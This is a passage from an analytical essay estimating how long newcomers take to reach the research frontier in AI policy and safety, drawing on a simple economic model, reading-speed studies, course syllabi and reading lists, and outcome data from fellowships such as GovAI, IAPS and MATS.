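A simple example, which isn't taken from Jones, gives an idea of how much larger a field should be because its training is short. Suppose the rewards in a field come to a fixed amount, R, for each hour of the working year, and everyone who has finished training shares them equally. Each person has a career of H hours, spends the first T of them on unpaid training, and could earn a total of W by doing something else. If N people share the rewards, each earns R × (H − T) / N over a career. People enter until this equals W, so the size of the field is

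N = R × (H − T) / W

A 35-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 70,000 hours. Training for 10,000 hours leaves 60,000, and training for 300 leaves 69,700, so the shorter training makes the field only 16% larger. The effect is greater for people who expect to work for less time.

| Length of career | Hours left after 10,000 hours of training | Hours left after 300 hours of training | How many times larger the field becomes |
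|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 hours (35 years) | 60,000 | 69,700 | 1.16 |
| 40,000 hours (20 years) | 30,000 | 39,700 | 1.32 |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 10,000 | 19,700 | 1.97 |
| 12,000 hours (6 years) | 2,000 | 11,700 | 5.85 |

A 22-year-old student would normally use the first row. The third row might suit a 55-year-old lawyer, or a younger person who expects AI systems to take over most research within ten years. Someone who thinks they have only six years to make a difference would have a very strong reason to avoid a field that takes five years to learn.

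The size of the reward pool matters more for most people, because doubling R doubles the number of people in the field regardless of career length. If AI policy had a tenth of the rewards of an established field and the same outside options, it would have only about 12% as many people over a 35-year career, despite the short training. Small rewards may therefore explain why a field that is easy to learn is nearly empty.

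The 16% depends on some debatable assumptions. Training comes at the start of a career, so its cost matters more to people who value money now over money later. If they discount future income by 5% a year, the field becomes about 35% larger instead of 16%. The example also assumes that people share a fixed total equally, which is a harsh form of crowding because newcomers add nothing to it. If each person's income fell only with the square root of the number of people, the field would again be about 35% larger with a 35-year career, and nearly four times as large with a ten-year career. But doubling the rewards would then also make it four times as large. Many doctoral students receive a stipend, which makes long training less costly than the example assumes and the increase from shortening it smaller.

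Rewards needn't be money. Someone who mainly wants to reduce the risk from AI may prefer a neglected field because one more person can do more good there. This should draw some people in even when the pay is poor, if they can afford to live on it.

### Short but disorganised fields

The model assumes that the effort needed to learn a field depends on how much knowledge there is. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton argued in 1972 that it also depends on how well the field's knowledge is organised. They called this codification and defined it as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations" (quoted in Oromaner, 1981, *The Quality of Scientific Scholarship and the "Graying" of the Academic Profession*).

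Physics is highly codified. A student who understands a few general laws can work out many particular results without memorising them, and so can reach the research front early. Sociology is less codified, and a student needs time to absorb many facts and small-scale theories that don't follow from one another. Zuckerman and Merton therefore thought experience should count for more in fields like sociology. They also thought it was harder in those fields to recognise a real contribution, so readers would rely more on the author's reputation and overlook work by young people.

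By this argument, a young field could take a long time to learn even though little has been written about it. A newcomer to AI policy might read separate papers on liability, export controls and limits on computing power, and find no general theory that their conclusions follow from. She would have to learn each debate separately and decide for herself which papers to trust. She might also have trouble getting established researchers to read her work, even if it was good.

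The sociologist Stephen Cole tested the codification hypothesis in 1979 and found little support for it. Physicists and sociologists made their first significant contribution at about the same age, and young psychologists were about as likely as young physicists and chemists to make important discoveries. Cole judged research quality largely by citations, and Oromaner doubted that citations were a good measure of originality. In one study of high-energy physics articles, about two-fifths of the references were perfunctory, meaning that readers didn't need them to understand the article.

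Jones's model would also predict the similar ages. If people in every field study until more education is no longer worthwhile, they will start contributing at about the same age whether their field is codified or not, though sociologists would know a smaller part of their field. So Cole's result doesn't rule out that codification affects how fast people learn. A better test would give beginners the same number of hours in two fields, then compare how much they understood.

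Stein-Perlman's estimate allows for some of this, since he thought a great reading list would cut the time from 300 hours to 150. But codification in Zuckerman and Merton's sense requires more than a list, because a newcomer with a good list still has to read most of what is on it, whereas a good theory would let her skip a lot of it.

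## What courses and reading lists show

Stein-Perlman's figure of 150 to 300 hours is for reading, so one can check it against how fast people read and how much the field's teachers and researchers ask newcomers to read.

### How much a person can read in 100 hours

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. People who learned English as a second language were slower. At the average speed, a person reads 1.43 million words in 100 hours, or about 180 papers of 8,000 words each.

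That leaves no time to reread, take notes or look up terms, which a beginner will need to do. Difficult texts also take longer. In one test that Brysbaert describes, students had six minutes to read college-level paragraphs and mark a word in each that didn't fit. They read only 130 to 154 words a minute. The psychologist Ronald Carver suggested that people read at different speeds for different purposes, which gives a rough way to allow for this.

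| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Papers in 100 hours | Papers in 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising (Carver) | 138 | 100 | 310 |
| Learning for a test (Carver) | 200 | 150 | 450 |
| Ordinary non-fiction reading (Brysbaert) | 238 | 180 | 540 |
| Skimming (Carver) | 450 | 340 | 1,010 |

Brysbaert found no evidence that people have these separate speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. Still, at these speeds, a reader could skim about 340 papers in Stein-Perlman's original 100 hours, or study about 310 very carefully in the newcomer's 300 hours. So if a few hundred papers contain everything important in an area, his hours are enough to read them.

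### What courses and lists ask for

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs free online courses on AI safety. It recommends starting with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours, with 15 for reading and writing and 10 for discussion in small groups. The course covers how AI is progressing, how it could cause harm and what people could do about it. Stein-Perlman allowed 20 hours of reading for basic context, by which he meant roughly the same material, so this part of his estimate looks about right.

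BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* course takes about 40 hours. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, plus a two-hour discussion. Participants don't need a technical qualification or an earlier course, though some familiarity with AI helps.

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* (2026) comes closer to the frontier. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how to prevent AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they are trying to. It used the list with people on a strategy fellowship. The core readings take four weeks, at under eight hours a week. The first week covers forecasting, the next two cover how AI systems might take over and how to control them, and the last covers governance and strategy. The compiler chose ideas that they and their colleagues use regularly, so someone who has done the readings should be able to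 follow much of the conversation at Redwood.

This is probably the best evidence that people can reach part of the frontier quickly, at least to the point of following current work. But the readers had already won places on a fellowship, so they may have known a lot beforehand. The list also concentrates on Redwood's interests, and its compiler was much less confident about the governance readings than about the rest.

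A university course requires more work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the syllabus for a Stanford course, assigns more than 120 readings. The page counts it lists total about 2,590, excluding supplementary and repeated readings. At 400 to 600 words a page and Brysbaert's average reading speed, that takes 70 to 110 hours. The 20 lectures take another 30 hours. The course has no prerequisites, but law students must write a final research paper of at least 25 pages. Nearly a third of the assigned pages are for classes on fairness, privacy, the economy, and copyright and free speech, and someone interested only in existential risk could skip most of those pages.

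*Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course* describes a course for people who have finished an introductory course. Its organisers had noticed that many such people knew the basics but not how to go further. They set two to four hours of reading for each of eight sessions, followed by a three-week project.

Stein-Perlman doesn't estimate how many hours his own lists take to read. *AI policy ideas* (2023) has roughly 80 items, from newspaper articles to long government reports. *Ideas for AI labs* (2023), its companion on what companies should do, is mainly for researchers and "certainly not meant to be read cover to cover". When a commenter told him that busy people would prefer a list of no more than 8,000 words in total, he agreed that such a list would be useful, but for a different audience. *Lab governance reading list* (2024), which he made for a single BlueDot session, has about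 15 main readings, and for several of these he recommended just a section or summary.

| Course or list | Hours | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, AGI strategy | 25 | Introduction |
| BlueDot Impact, governance | About 40 | Introduction, mainly for professionals |
| Redwood Research | Under 32 | Background for research fellows, close to the frontier on some topics |
| Persily and colleagues | 100 to 140, including lectures | Broad university introduction |
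| *Deep Dive* | 16 to 32 of reading, plus sessions and a project | Intermediate |
| *AI policy ideas* | Not stated, about 80 items | Reference list for going further |
| *Lab governance reading list* | Not stated, about 15 readings | One session of a course |

Doing everything in the first five rows would take about 220 to 270 hours, excluding assignments and projects. Stein-Perlman allowed close to that much time for one area, but these hours would be spread over all four and would often repeat material. None of the courses claims to take people to the frontier. Most stop after a few dozen hours, so they support his figure for basic context but don't test the rest of his estimate.

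The length of a course is also weak evidence of how much there is to learn. In early 2025, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, which BlueDot ran, took about 60 hours over 12 weeks, including a four-week project. The readings in a self-paced edition, *AI Governance Course* (2025), took about 16 hours. In July 2026 BlueDot Impact listed its governance course at 25 hours, and the current version takes about 40. The amount a person needs to know about AI governance can't have changed like that. Organisers presumably have to choose a length that people with jobs will accept. Student groups ask for even less. Sam Marks, replying to Stein-Perlman, described a technical course at Harvard with an hour of reading a week for seven weeks. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week course at MIT, has no work outside its meetings.

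Stein-Perlman said he hadn't read everything on his policy list, or even skimmed everything in its section on specific ideas. For the opening section, he recommended reading the first five or so entries carefully and skipping the rest. So in practice, the "everything important" in his estimate meant a small part of what he had collected, and a beginner would need someone else to choose that part.

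### The main works of 2025 and 2026

The next table lists recent works that a newcomer to each area would need, all taken from the Stanford, Redwood or BlueDot lists. The BlueDot lists include *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, an earlier version of the governance course. The page counts come from Persily and colleagues, and the reading times come from Redwood Research.

| Area | Works | Length, where stated |
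|---|---|---|
| AI policy | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 55 pages |
| | *America's AI Action Plan* | 26 pages |
| | California's SB 53 | 6 pages |
| | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summary for policymakers | |
| | *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* | |
| AI corporate governance | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* | |
| | Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI's Model Spec | |
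| | *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* | 30 minutes |
| | The AI Futures Project's scenario of a takeover by a chief executive | 20 minutes |
| | *Ten people on the inside* | 5 minutes |
| AI forecasting | *AI 2027* | 71 pages, or 3 hours |
| | *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* | 1.5 hours |
| | *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | 30 minutes |
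| | AI Futures Model, December 2025 update | |
| Macrostrategy | *AI as Normal Technology* | 41 pages |
| | *Superintelligence Strategy* | 34 pages |
| | *Better Futures*, a series by the research group Forethought | 5 essays |
| | *AI-enabled coups* | |

Some of these belong in more than one row. The EU's code, for example, covers both what companies must do and what governments should require.

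At 500 words a page, the works with stated lengths take about three hours to read for AI policy, one for corporate governance, five for forecasting and two and a half for macrostrategy. Even if the works without stated lengths took three times as long in total, a newcomer could read everything in the table in under 50 hours. Judged only by the volume of reading, Stein-Perlman's estimate of 600 to 1,200 hours therefore looks ample, because the recent works that teachers consider essential leave most of that time for older and more specialised material.

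Reading times can understate the work involved. Redwood asks its fellows to put their own assumptions into the web version of the AI Futures Model and report the resulting forecast. It also asks them how two ways of measuring AI progress differ, and which they would rather extrapolate. A person could read both descriptions in an hour and then spend a week on a good answer. The lab governance readings in the table are short partly because they are commentary. To judge whether the commentary is fair, a newcomer would also have to read the companies' own safety policies and test results.

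### How quickly the reading changes

Stein-Perlman worried that any list he made would be out of date in six months. His policy list had gone out of date in less than four months. He last updated it on 10 July 2023, and on 30 October he added a note that he had fallen months behind and that there was "lots of new stuff", much of it about the British government's upcoming summit on AI safety. He wrote the note a week before he gave the six-month estimate, so he may have had this experience in mind.

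About 70% of the readings on the Stanford syllabus are dated 2024 or 2025, which gives an idea of how much has changed since then. Much of the new material in AI policy is law, though teachers of a fashionable subject may also prefer new readings even when old ones would do. In 2023, a course could mostly assign proposals. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) includes a research agenda from 2018 and *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, which Stein-Perlman used as his example of a good overview. A newcomer now also has to know what the EU's AI Act requires and how California's rules compare.

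A change in government policy can also suddenly make a reading obsolete. The Stanford students had to read 21 pages on the AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden administration rule on exports of AI chips. The supplementary readings for the same class include the Commerce Department's one-page announcement that it was rescinding the rule. The paper may still be worth reading for its account of how export controls work, but a student who read only that would be badly wrong about current policy.

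Corporate governance has changed in a similar way. Stein-Perlman's 2024 list relies on 2023 posts about responsible scaling policies, in which companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and on the beta version of OpenAI's policy. BlueDot's 2026 readings include a comparison of several companies' policies. There are more documents now, but a newcomer can start with the comparison instead of reading every policy in full. Opinions have shifted too. A commenter on the 2024 list wanted it to include people who think such policies won't work at all, and believed that many in AI safety had been more hopeful about companies governing themselves one to three years earlier.

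In forecasting, new models replace old ones. Redwood now lists *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, an influential model from 2023, as optional and calls it "somewhat obsoleted" by later work. Measurements also change. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa wrote that this length had grown about sixfold in the nine months after METR's paper on it. Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, also corrected the common misunderstanding that the figure is how long an AI system can work on its own. A newcomer who reads the original paper also needs the latest results and the corrections.

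Course organisers struggle to keep their material up to date. Between March and June 2026, BlueDot made one of the main readings in a governance unit optional. In August, the course's contents page still marked several parts as work in progress, including those on international governance and how much control governments should have over advanced AI. AIGS, a Canadian group, last updated its policy course in October 2025 and says it lacks the capacity to keep it current.

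But some readings last much longer than six months. The expert survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* and Holden Karnofsky's essay on how companies should decide when to deploy powerful AI appear on both of Stein-Perlman's lists about companies, which he made 15 months apart. Redwood still recommends *What failure looks like*, from 2019, and chapters by Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s. So an "out of date" list is usually missing something, and only sometimes are the readings on it no longer worth reading. Lists go out of date soonest in policy and forecasting, and more slowly in macrostrategy, where arguments don't depend on which rule is in force. Even there, Redwood warns that new readings have largely superseded the ones it lists on acausal cooperation, the idea that agents who can't influence each other may still have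 reason to cooperate.

Keeping up may not take very long for someone who knows what to read. The Stanford readings from 2024 and 2025 come to about four a month, averaging 23 pages each. At 500 words a page, that is three and a half hours of reading a month. But the teachers chose these readings with hindsight. Someone following the field as it happens has to look through many more papers to find the four that will matter, and syllabuses don't show how long that takes.

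### How much people think one should read

Michael Townsend disagreed with Stein-Perlman. He had spent much more than 100 hours reading about AI policy, including the whole AI Safety Fundamentals course, and still felt strongly that there was a lot he didn't know. He regularly found new work that taught him something. He said he might have been reading the wrong things and would welcome a better list.

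Townsend's account and the 100-hour figure are each one person's impression, but Townsend is closer to the newcomer the figure is meant to describe. His experience is stronger evidence against 100 hours than against 300, since he didn't say how far past 100 he had gone. Finding new and insightful work is also normal at the frontier, as it is for physicists throughout their careers, and Stein-Perlman's definition allows for this. Townsend's sense that there was a lot he didn't know is harder to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's claim, unless the gaps he felt were mostly in specialist detail.

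One commenter in a late 2022 forum discussion recommended far less reading, suggesting that people who wanted to contribute to AI governance first spend at least ten hours reading and ten hours in conversation. The commenter argued that it helps to know about the chip supply chain, antitrust law and US-China relations, and that it is hard to learn firsthand how governments and AI companies work. People who share this background also find it easier to work with other researchers and funders.

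Another participant doubted that policy papers help much in forming ideas. This person thought everyone was still mostly confused about AI governance, so newcomers could contribute usefully without having read the existing work. They also considered much of that work political advocacy presented as research. When a claim in a paper had puzzled them, it had often turned out that the author didn't believe it and had written it for a political purpose. A third participant agreed that papers had limited use for forming hypotheses, and thought the most valuable thinking was often private. But they thought anyone who wants to work on strategy must eventually learn to read such papers and see what their authors are trying to achieve.

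The participants disagreed less than it seems. The sceptic accepted that ten hours of reading and many hours of conversation were clearly worthwhile. Twenty hours was suggested as sensible preparation for trying to contribute, and nobody claimed it would bring a person to the frontier. Stein-Perlman was estimating how long it takes to read what matters, and a person can add something useful to a young field well before finishing that reading.

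If the sceptic is right, Stein-Perlman may have overestimated how much reading a person needs and underestimated the difficulty of everything else. A newcomer who spent a few hundred hours on papers that leave out their authors' real reasons would be able to repeat the arguments without knowing which ones to believe. But the case for reading less is weaker than it was in 2022, because there is now much more material like the EU's rules. A person can speculate about how countries might cooperate on AI without having read much, but has to know the EU's rules to say how it should enforce them.

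### What reading hours can't measure

People with different backgrounds can learn very different amounts from the same paper in the same time. The Stanford course includes *Scaling laws for neural language models*, a 19-page paper on how AI models improve with more data and computing power, which takes about 40 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. In that time, a graduate in machine learning could judge whether the equations fit the data and how far they can be extrapolated. A lawyer might finish just as quickly but would have to take the conclusions on trust.

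Lawyers have an advantage in reading the EU's code of practice. An engineer can read all 55 pages in about two hours and understand every sentence without knowing which obligations a regulator could enforce or how a court would interpret a vague one. Economists have an advantage in forecasting. Whether AI systems that do AI research would cause an explosion in progress depends partly on how quickly research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and economists have studied this in other industries. Choosing defensible values for a forecasting model takes a different skill from moving the sliders in a web app.

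For a lawyer, 150 to 300 hours may therefore be about right for AI policy but much too low for AI forecasting, where she would first have to learn some statistics and machine learning. A machine learning engineer would instead need the extra time for policy. A law professor, a political theorist and two computer scientists share the teaching of the Stanford course, even though it is meant for beginners.

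## How soon newcomers produce research

Someone who has read a field's main works may still be unable to add to it. Fellowships give some evidence of how long it takes to become able to. A fellow spends a few months on a research project under a more experienced supervisor. If specialists accept the result as new and sound, the fellow has reached the frontier in the stricter sense, at least on one topic.

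### Fellowships and their results

GovAI, a research organisation in London, runs one of the main fellowships in AI governance. Fellows choose a project, work on it under supervision and attend seminars about the rest of the field. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* lasts twelve weeks, from 18 January to 9 April, or about 480 hours at 40 hours a week.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 81 fellows for that year, though the director's introduction says 74. GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including other parts of AI safety. This is a good employment record, but it doesn't show how many fellows produced new research. GovAI lists 28 papers and reports from 2025 without marking any as a fellow's work, and some alumni jobs may involve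 no research.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a similar programme. Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026) advertises the latest round as three months of full-time, mentored work, open to anyone from undergraduates to senior experts. IAPS has described what each of its first twelve fellows did in 2024. Christopher Covino developed recommendations for the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board and published an article on how AI companies could regulate themselves as the electricity industry does. Tao Burga co-wrote a paper on what US chip firms would gain from building governance mechanisms into their chips. Two others worked on the EU's code of practice. Seven of the twelve moved to new positions related to AI governance or forecasting, including three who joined The Future Society, an AI policy organisation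 whose projects they had worked on as fellows.

For technical research, the best data come from MATS, which pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. MATS's *Winter 2024* describes a main programme of 10 to 12 weeks, followed by an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which adds roughly 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The typical fellow therefore gets 1,500 to 2,500 hours of supported research, compared with 480 in the main programme alone. By its latest count, MATS has trained more than 500 researchers, who have co-authored over 200 papers.

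| Programme | Full-time hours | Research reported | Later work | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 480 | One project per fellow, number of papers not given | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles after a year | GovAI |
| IAPS, 2024 | About 500 | Articles, papers and recommendations | 7 of 12 in new positions related to AI | Tallied from IAPS's descriptions |
| MATS | 400 to 480, plus 1,000 to 2,000 for most | Over 200 papers from over 500 people | 80% of those who finished before 2025 in AI safety or security | MATS |

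Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a count made outside the programmes. Clay collected the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including these three, and found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He classified them quickly, partly with AI tools, and calls the figure directional. He could include only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

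MATS has published more than the other programmes about what its fellows write. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. MATS reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during the programme or since. The most common publication was a post on LessWrong, a public forum with no peer review. MATS also credits its summer 2024 fellows with contributions to a paper that won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

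A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked about papers at top conferences. An unsigned analysis of the replies to MATS breaks down the results for 106 people by programme. The table combines the smaller groups.

| Programme attended | People | Any publication | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth to sixth | 43 | 79% | 47% |
| Seventh | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Eighth (most recent) | 33 | 36% | 18% |

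Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, so the true percentages may be lower. But the differences between the rows suggest that a peer-reviewed paper usually takes longer than twelve weeks. This fits the 2024 timetable, in which the MATS extension phase began on 1 April and papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference, were due on 22 May. Some of the delay is just waiting for reviewers, and people from older programmes have had time to write papers that had little to do with MATS, so we can't tell from the survey how many hours a first paper took.

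Peer review is also a poor test of governance research, because much of that research appears as think tank reports. Specialists could instead rate fellows' reports alongside those of established researchers, without being told who wrote which.

### Training before the fellowship

The figure of 480 hours leaves out what fellows learned before they arrived. Among the IAPS fellows, Christian Chung had spent over a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government and was working on a doctorate at Princeton. Covino had been a policy director for cybersecurity in the Los Angeles mayor's office. Jamie Bernardi was hardly a newcomer, since he had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs the introductory courses, and had already done a GovAI fellowship.

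GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* is similarly open to both people early in their careers and experienced researchers from adjacent fields. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), some fellows worked on topics entirely new to them, while others extended their previous work. For technical research, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd once wrote that the ideal applicant would have research experience in a subject like computer science, mathematics or physics, preferably at postgraduate level, and the equivalent of an introductory course on AI safety.

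The next table adds the hours spent on earlier degrees to a 480-hour fellowship. As in the estimates for doctorates, it assumes 3,700 hours for an undergraduate degree and 2,162 for each year of postgraduate study. It also assumes that a master's degree takes one year. The last row repeats the earlier example of a doctoral student who publishes a first paper after three years.

| Path to a first research project | Hours since college | Hours including college |
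|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, then fellowship | 480 | 4,200 |
| Bachelor's and master's degrees, then fellowship | 2,600 | 6,300 |
| Doctorate in the physical sciences, then fellowship | 12,800 | 16,500 |
| Doctoral student's first paper after three years | 6,500 | 10,200 |

In MATS's 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. With that mix, the average fellow would have trained for about 3,800 hours since college by the end of the fellowship, or 7,500 hours including college. A doctoral student's first paper takes nearly 14 times as long as a 480-hour fellowship, but only 1.7 times as long as the fellow's whole training since college. Including college for both lowers the ratio to 1.4.

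These totals are rough and probably make the two paths look more alike than they are. A year spent on particle physics teaches someone how to do research but little about AI, and the pivot penalty suggests that researchers lose some of their advantage when they change fields. The totals also leave out jobs and unfinished doctorates, and they may include a few degrees earned after the programme, because MATS asked about degrees some time later. People with only a bachelor's degree have far fewer hours than the average.

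Stein-Perlman may not have meant to include college or earlier careers, which is reasonable if he is claiming only that an educated person can get up to speed quickly. But then the comparison should be with a trained chemist or engineer who moves into physics, who also wouldn't need 10,000 more hours.

Some fellows also had earlier AI safety training. Clay found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one he studied and 11.1% did one afterwards. At IAPS, four of the twelve fellows had already done one. A second twelve-week fellowship brings the total to 960 hours, still much less time than a degree takes. Most fellows listed no earlier fellowship, so programmes seem to bring in people from outside the field.

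### Selection and the mentor's share

Fellowships choose people who are likely to do well anyway. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer programme. When the acceptance rate was about 15%, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, including some who had already done AI safety research. The 480 hours are therefore a better guide to how much time a talented, well-prepared person needs than to how much an average newcomer needs.

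Some of these people would have produced research without the programme. Half of the summer 2023 fellows told MATS that they might have spent the summer on independent research instead, and 46% that they might have built up their skills on their own. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is a weak claim. About a quarter said the programme had brought publication forward by at least a month. All of these answers are guesses about what would have happened without the programme, and most of the respondents liked it.

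MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variance in mentors' ratings of their fellows, depending on the year. It suggests that performance depends heavily on what happens after admission, such as the project and the fit with the mentor. That may be true, but the analysis covers only people who got in, so the low figures don't show that selection matters little. If nearly all of the fellows had enough preparation, differences in preparation wouldn't predict their ratings, even if someone with too little would have failed.

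A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as the roughly 63 people MATS put on its waiting list in 2026. If those who never got in had published about as much after three years as those who did, this would suggest that the program's 480 hours added little to the effect of earlier training and ability.

Mentors also contribute to the fellows' output. In the summer 2023 programme, 61% of fellows thought that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. One respondent to the 2024 survey said the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Collins found something similar among physicists, where outsiders learned things from talking to specialists that they couldn't have learned from journals. Someone working alone from a reading list would probably need more than 480 hours to learn the same things, and might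 never learn some of them.

The respondents found mentors less useful when the mentors had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. A fellow's paper therefore depends on the mentor's many hours of training as well as the fellow's own. In Jones's model, people can innovate while knowing only a small part of their field if their teammates know the rest. A fellow and a mentor are such a team. Their joint paper is good evidence that a newcomer can help advance the frontier within a few months, but weaker evidence that the newcomer could have done so alone.

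This doesn't bias a comparison with a doctoral student's first paper in an established field, because the student has a supervisor too.

### Contributing without advanced training

Some people have contributed quickly with little formal training. Burga had no advanced degree and had only recently finished his bachelor's when he became an IAPS fellow. Besides the paper on chips, he wrote a literature review of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. He had some preparation, because he had studied the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems while at Brown University. Afterwards he took up a fellowship at another think tank and worked on AI governance at New York University.

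Cody Rushing, one of the alumni whose testimonials MATS has published, was still a computer science undergraduate when he was working with Redwood Research on how to control AI systems. Another, Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, wrote in his testimonial that he had "no academic background" and hardly recognised the person he had been eight months earlier. This suggests he learned a lot, but he didn't mention any research that specialists accepted.

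These cases show that some people can do useful AI safety research without a doctorate. They don't show how common such people are, because programmes advertise their successes and say less about fellows who struggled. Better evidence is that 40% of MATS respondents had only a bachelor's degree, which suggests that Rushing and Feuillade-Montixi aren't rare exceptions. It would help to know how many of that 40% had published, and whether they published as often as respondents with doctorates.

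The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports in its guide *AI safety technical research* that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields, "sometimes in less than a year". It warns that others may need several years to build the necessary skills. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so even the quick cases could involve several times Stein-Perlman's 300 hours, on top of a quantitative education.

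The guide also quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as saying it would probably want to interview someone for a research engineering job if they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. This measures something different from Stein-Perlman's similar-sounding estimate, because it counts only the hours after a person knows enough to attempt a reproduction. Reproducing a result is also good practice for research but doesn't add to the field.

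Theoretical work has less formal requirements, but they are not obviously lower. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, experience with tasks such as proving theorems, and evidence that the person had thought a lot about alignment. Someone could meet those standards without a doctorate, though probably not after 300 hours starting from scratch.

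These times are all for technical research. A governance researcher usually doesn't need the months of programming practice, so might retrain faster. But they might spend the time saved learning law, economics or how a government department works, and 80,000 Hours' guide doesn't estimate how long that takes.

### Learning what to study

A first paper shows that a newcomer can answer a question, but choosing a question worth answering is a separate skill. That skill matters a great deal in AI governance, where a careful paper on the wrong topic may help nobody.

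Fellowships leave some of this choice to newcomers. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select the specific project. But fellows choose within an area their mentor already works in, and MATS says fellows and mentors develop research directions together, with fellows becoming more independent over the programme.

GovAI's fellows have a freer choice of topic, but GovAI also looks for the ability to choose well when it admits them. Its *DC Fellowship 2025/26* lists judgement among the selection criteria, defined as the ability to prioritise between different directions and sense which are feasible. Some fellows who choose good topics could therefore probably have done so before the fellowship.

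Limited evidence on how well fellows can plan their own research comes from MATS, where everyone in the winter 2023–24 programme wrote a research plan and alumni graded the plans. The median score was 76 out of 100, according to MATS. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how the same graders would have marked plans by established researchers. At the end of the programme, over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to their career.

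80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a doctorate is probably practice in setting and carrying out your own research agenda. It reports that the vast majority of people who lead technical safety research have a doctorate. They may not have needed it, since employers may use doctorates as a filter and ambitious researchers may be more likely to get them anyway. 80,000 Hours also says that people can become research leads by first working on other people's projects. Either route takes years. After twelve weeks at MATS, most fellows go on to do more research with a mentor.

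Experience may count for less in AI forecasting than in fields whose experts are usually right. GovAI's researchers asked biology experts and forecasters how AI might affect the risk of epidemics, and found that AI models had already passed thresholds the experts hadn't expected them to reach until after 2030. If specialists can be that wrong, a newcomer may have less to catch up on. But the newcomer could be just as wrong, and would have fewer past mistakes to learn from.

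### What AI tools might change

AI tools can help newcomers produce research faster without helping them understand the field any sooner. GovAI's 2025 work included a randomised controlled trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested. Someone writing about AI policy might see similar gains when summarising a law or drafting a rule. But a person who finishes a legal memo in half the time hasn't necessarily learned any more law, and may have learned less if they relied on the tool for the reading.

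Suppose a fellow spends 160 of the 480 hours learning the topic and the other 320 producing a paper. If AI raised productivity by 34% in the second part only, the project would take about 400 hours. A gain of 140% would cut that to about 290 hours. Even the larger gain would save only about 5% of the average MATS respondent's 3,800 hours of training since college.

AI would bring the frontier much closer only if it sped up learning, which it plausibly can do, at least for some people. An assistant can explain an unfamiliar term immediately. It can also suggest which parts of a long report to skip, something Stein-Perlman thought newcomers were bad at judging. AI can also let people do without some skills. GovAI's director writes that people with no technical background are now building complex software. A lawyer interested in AI forecasting could therefore ask an assistant for a statistical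 model she couldn't program herself.

She would still have to decide whether to believe its results. She could ask the AI to criticise the model's assumptions, but she would need to tell serious criticisms from trivial ones. So AI might remove most of the programming from her 300 hours but leave much of the economics and statistics.

In three MATS programmes, applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got a place but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This is a reason to doubt that programming skill distinguishes the better researchers. Tools that write code might therefore let more people begin technical research without making them much better at choosing or interpreting experiments. As with the other ratings, though, this result covers only people who were good enough to be admitted.

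One could measure how AI assistants affect learning by giving two groups of newcomers 300 hours to study AI policy. Only one group would have an assistant while studying, and both would then answer specialists' questions without one. If the assisted group gave better answers, AI would have shortened the path to the frontier in Stein-Perlman's sense. If it did no better, its members might still write better papers while they had the assistant, but they would be relying on it where they were least able to notice its mistakes.
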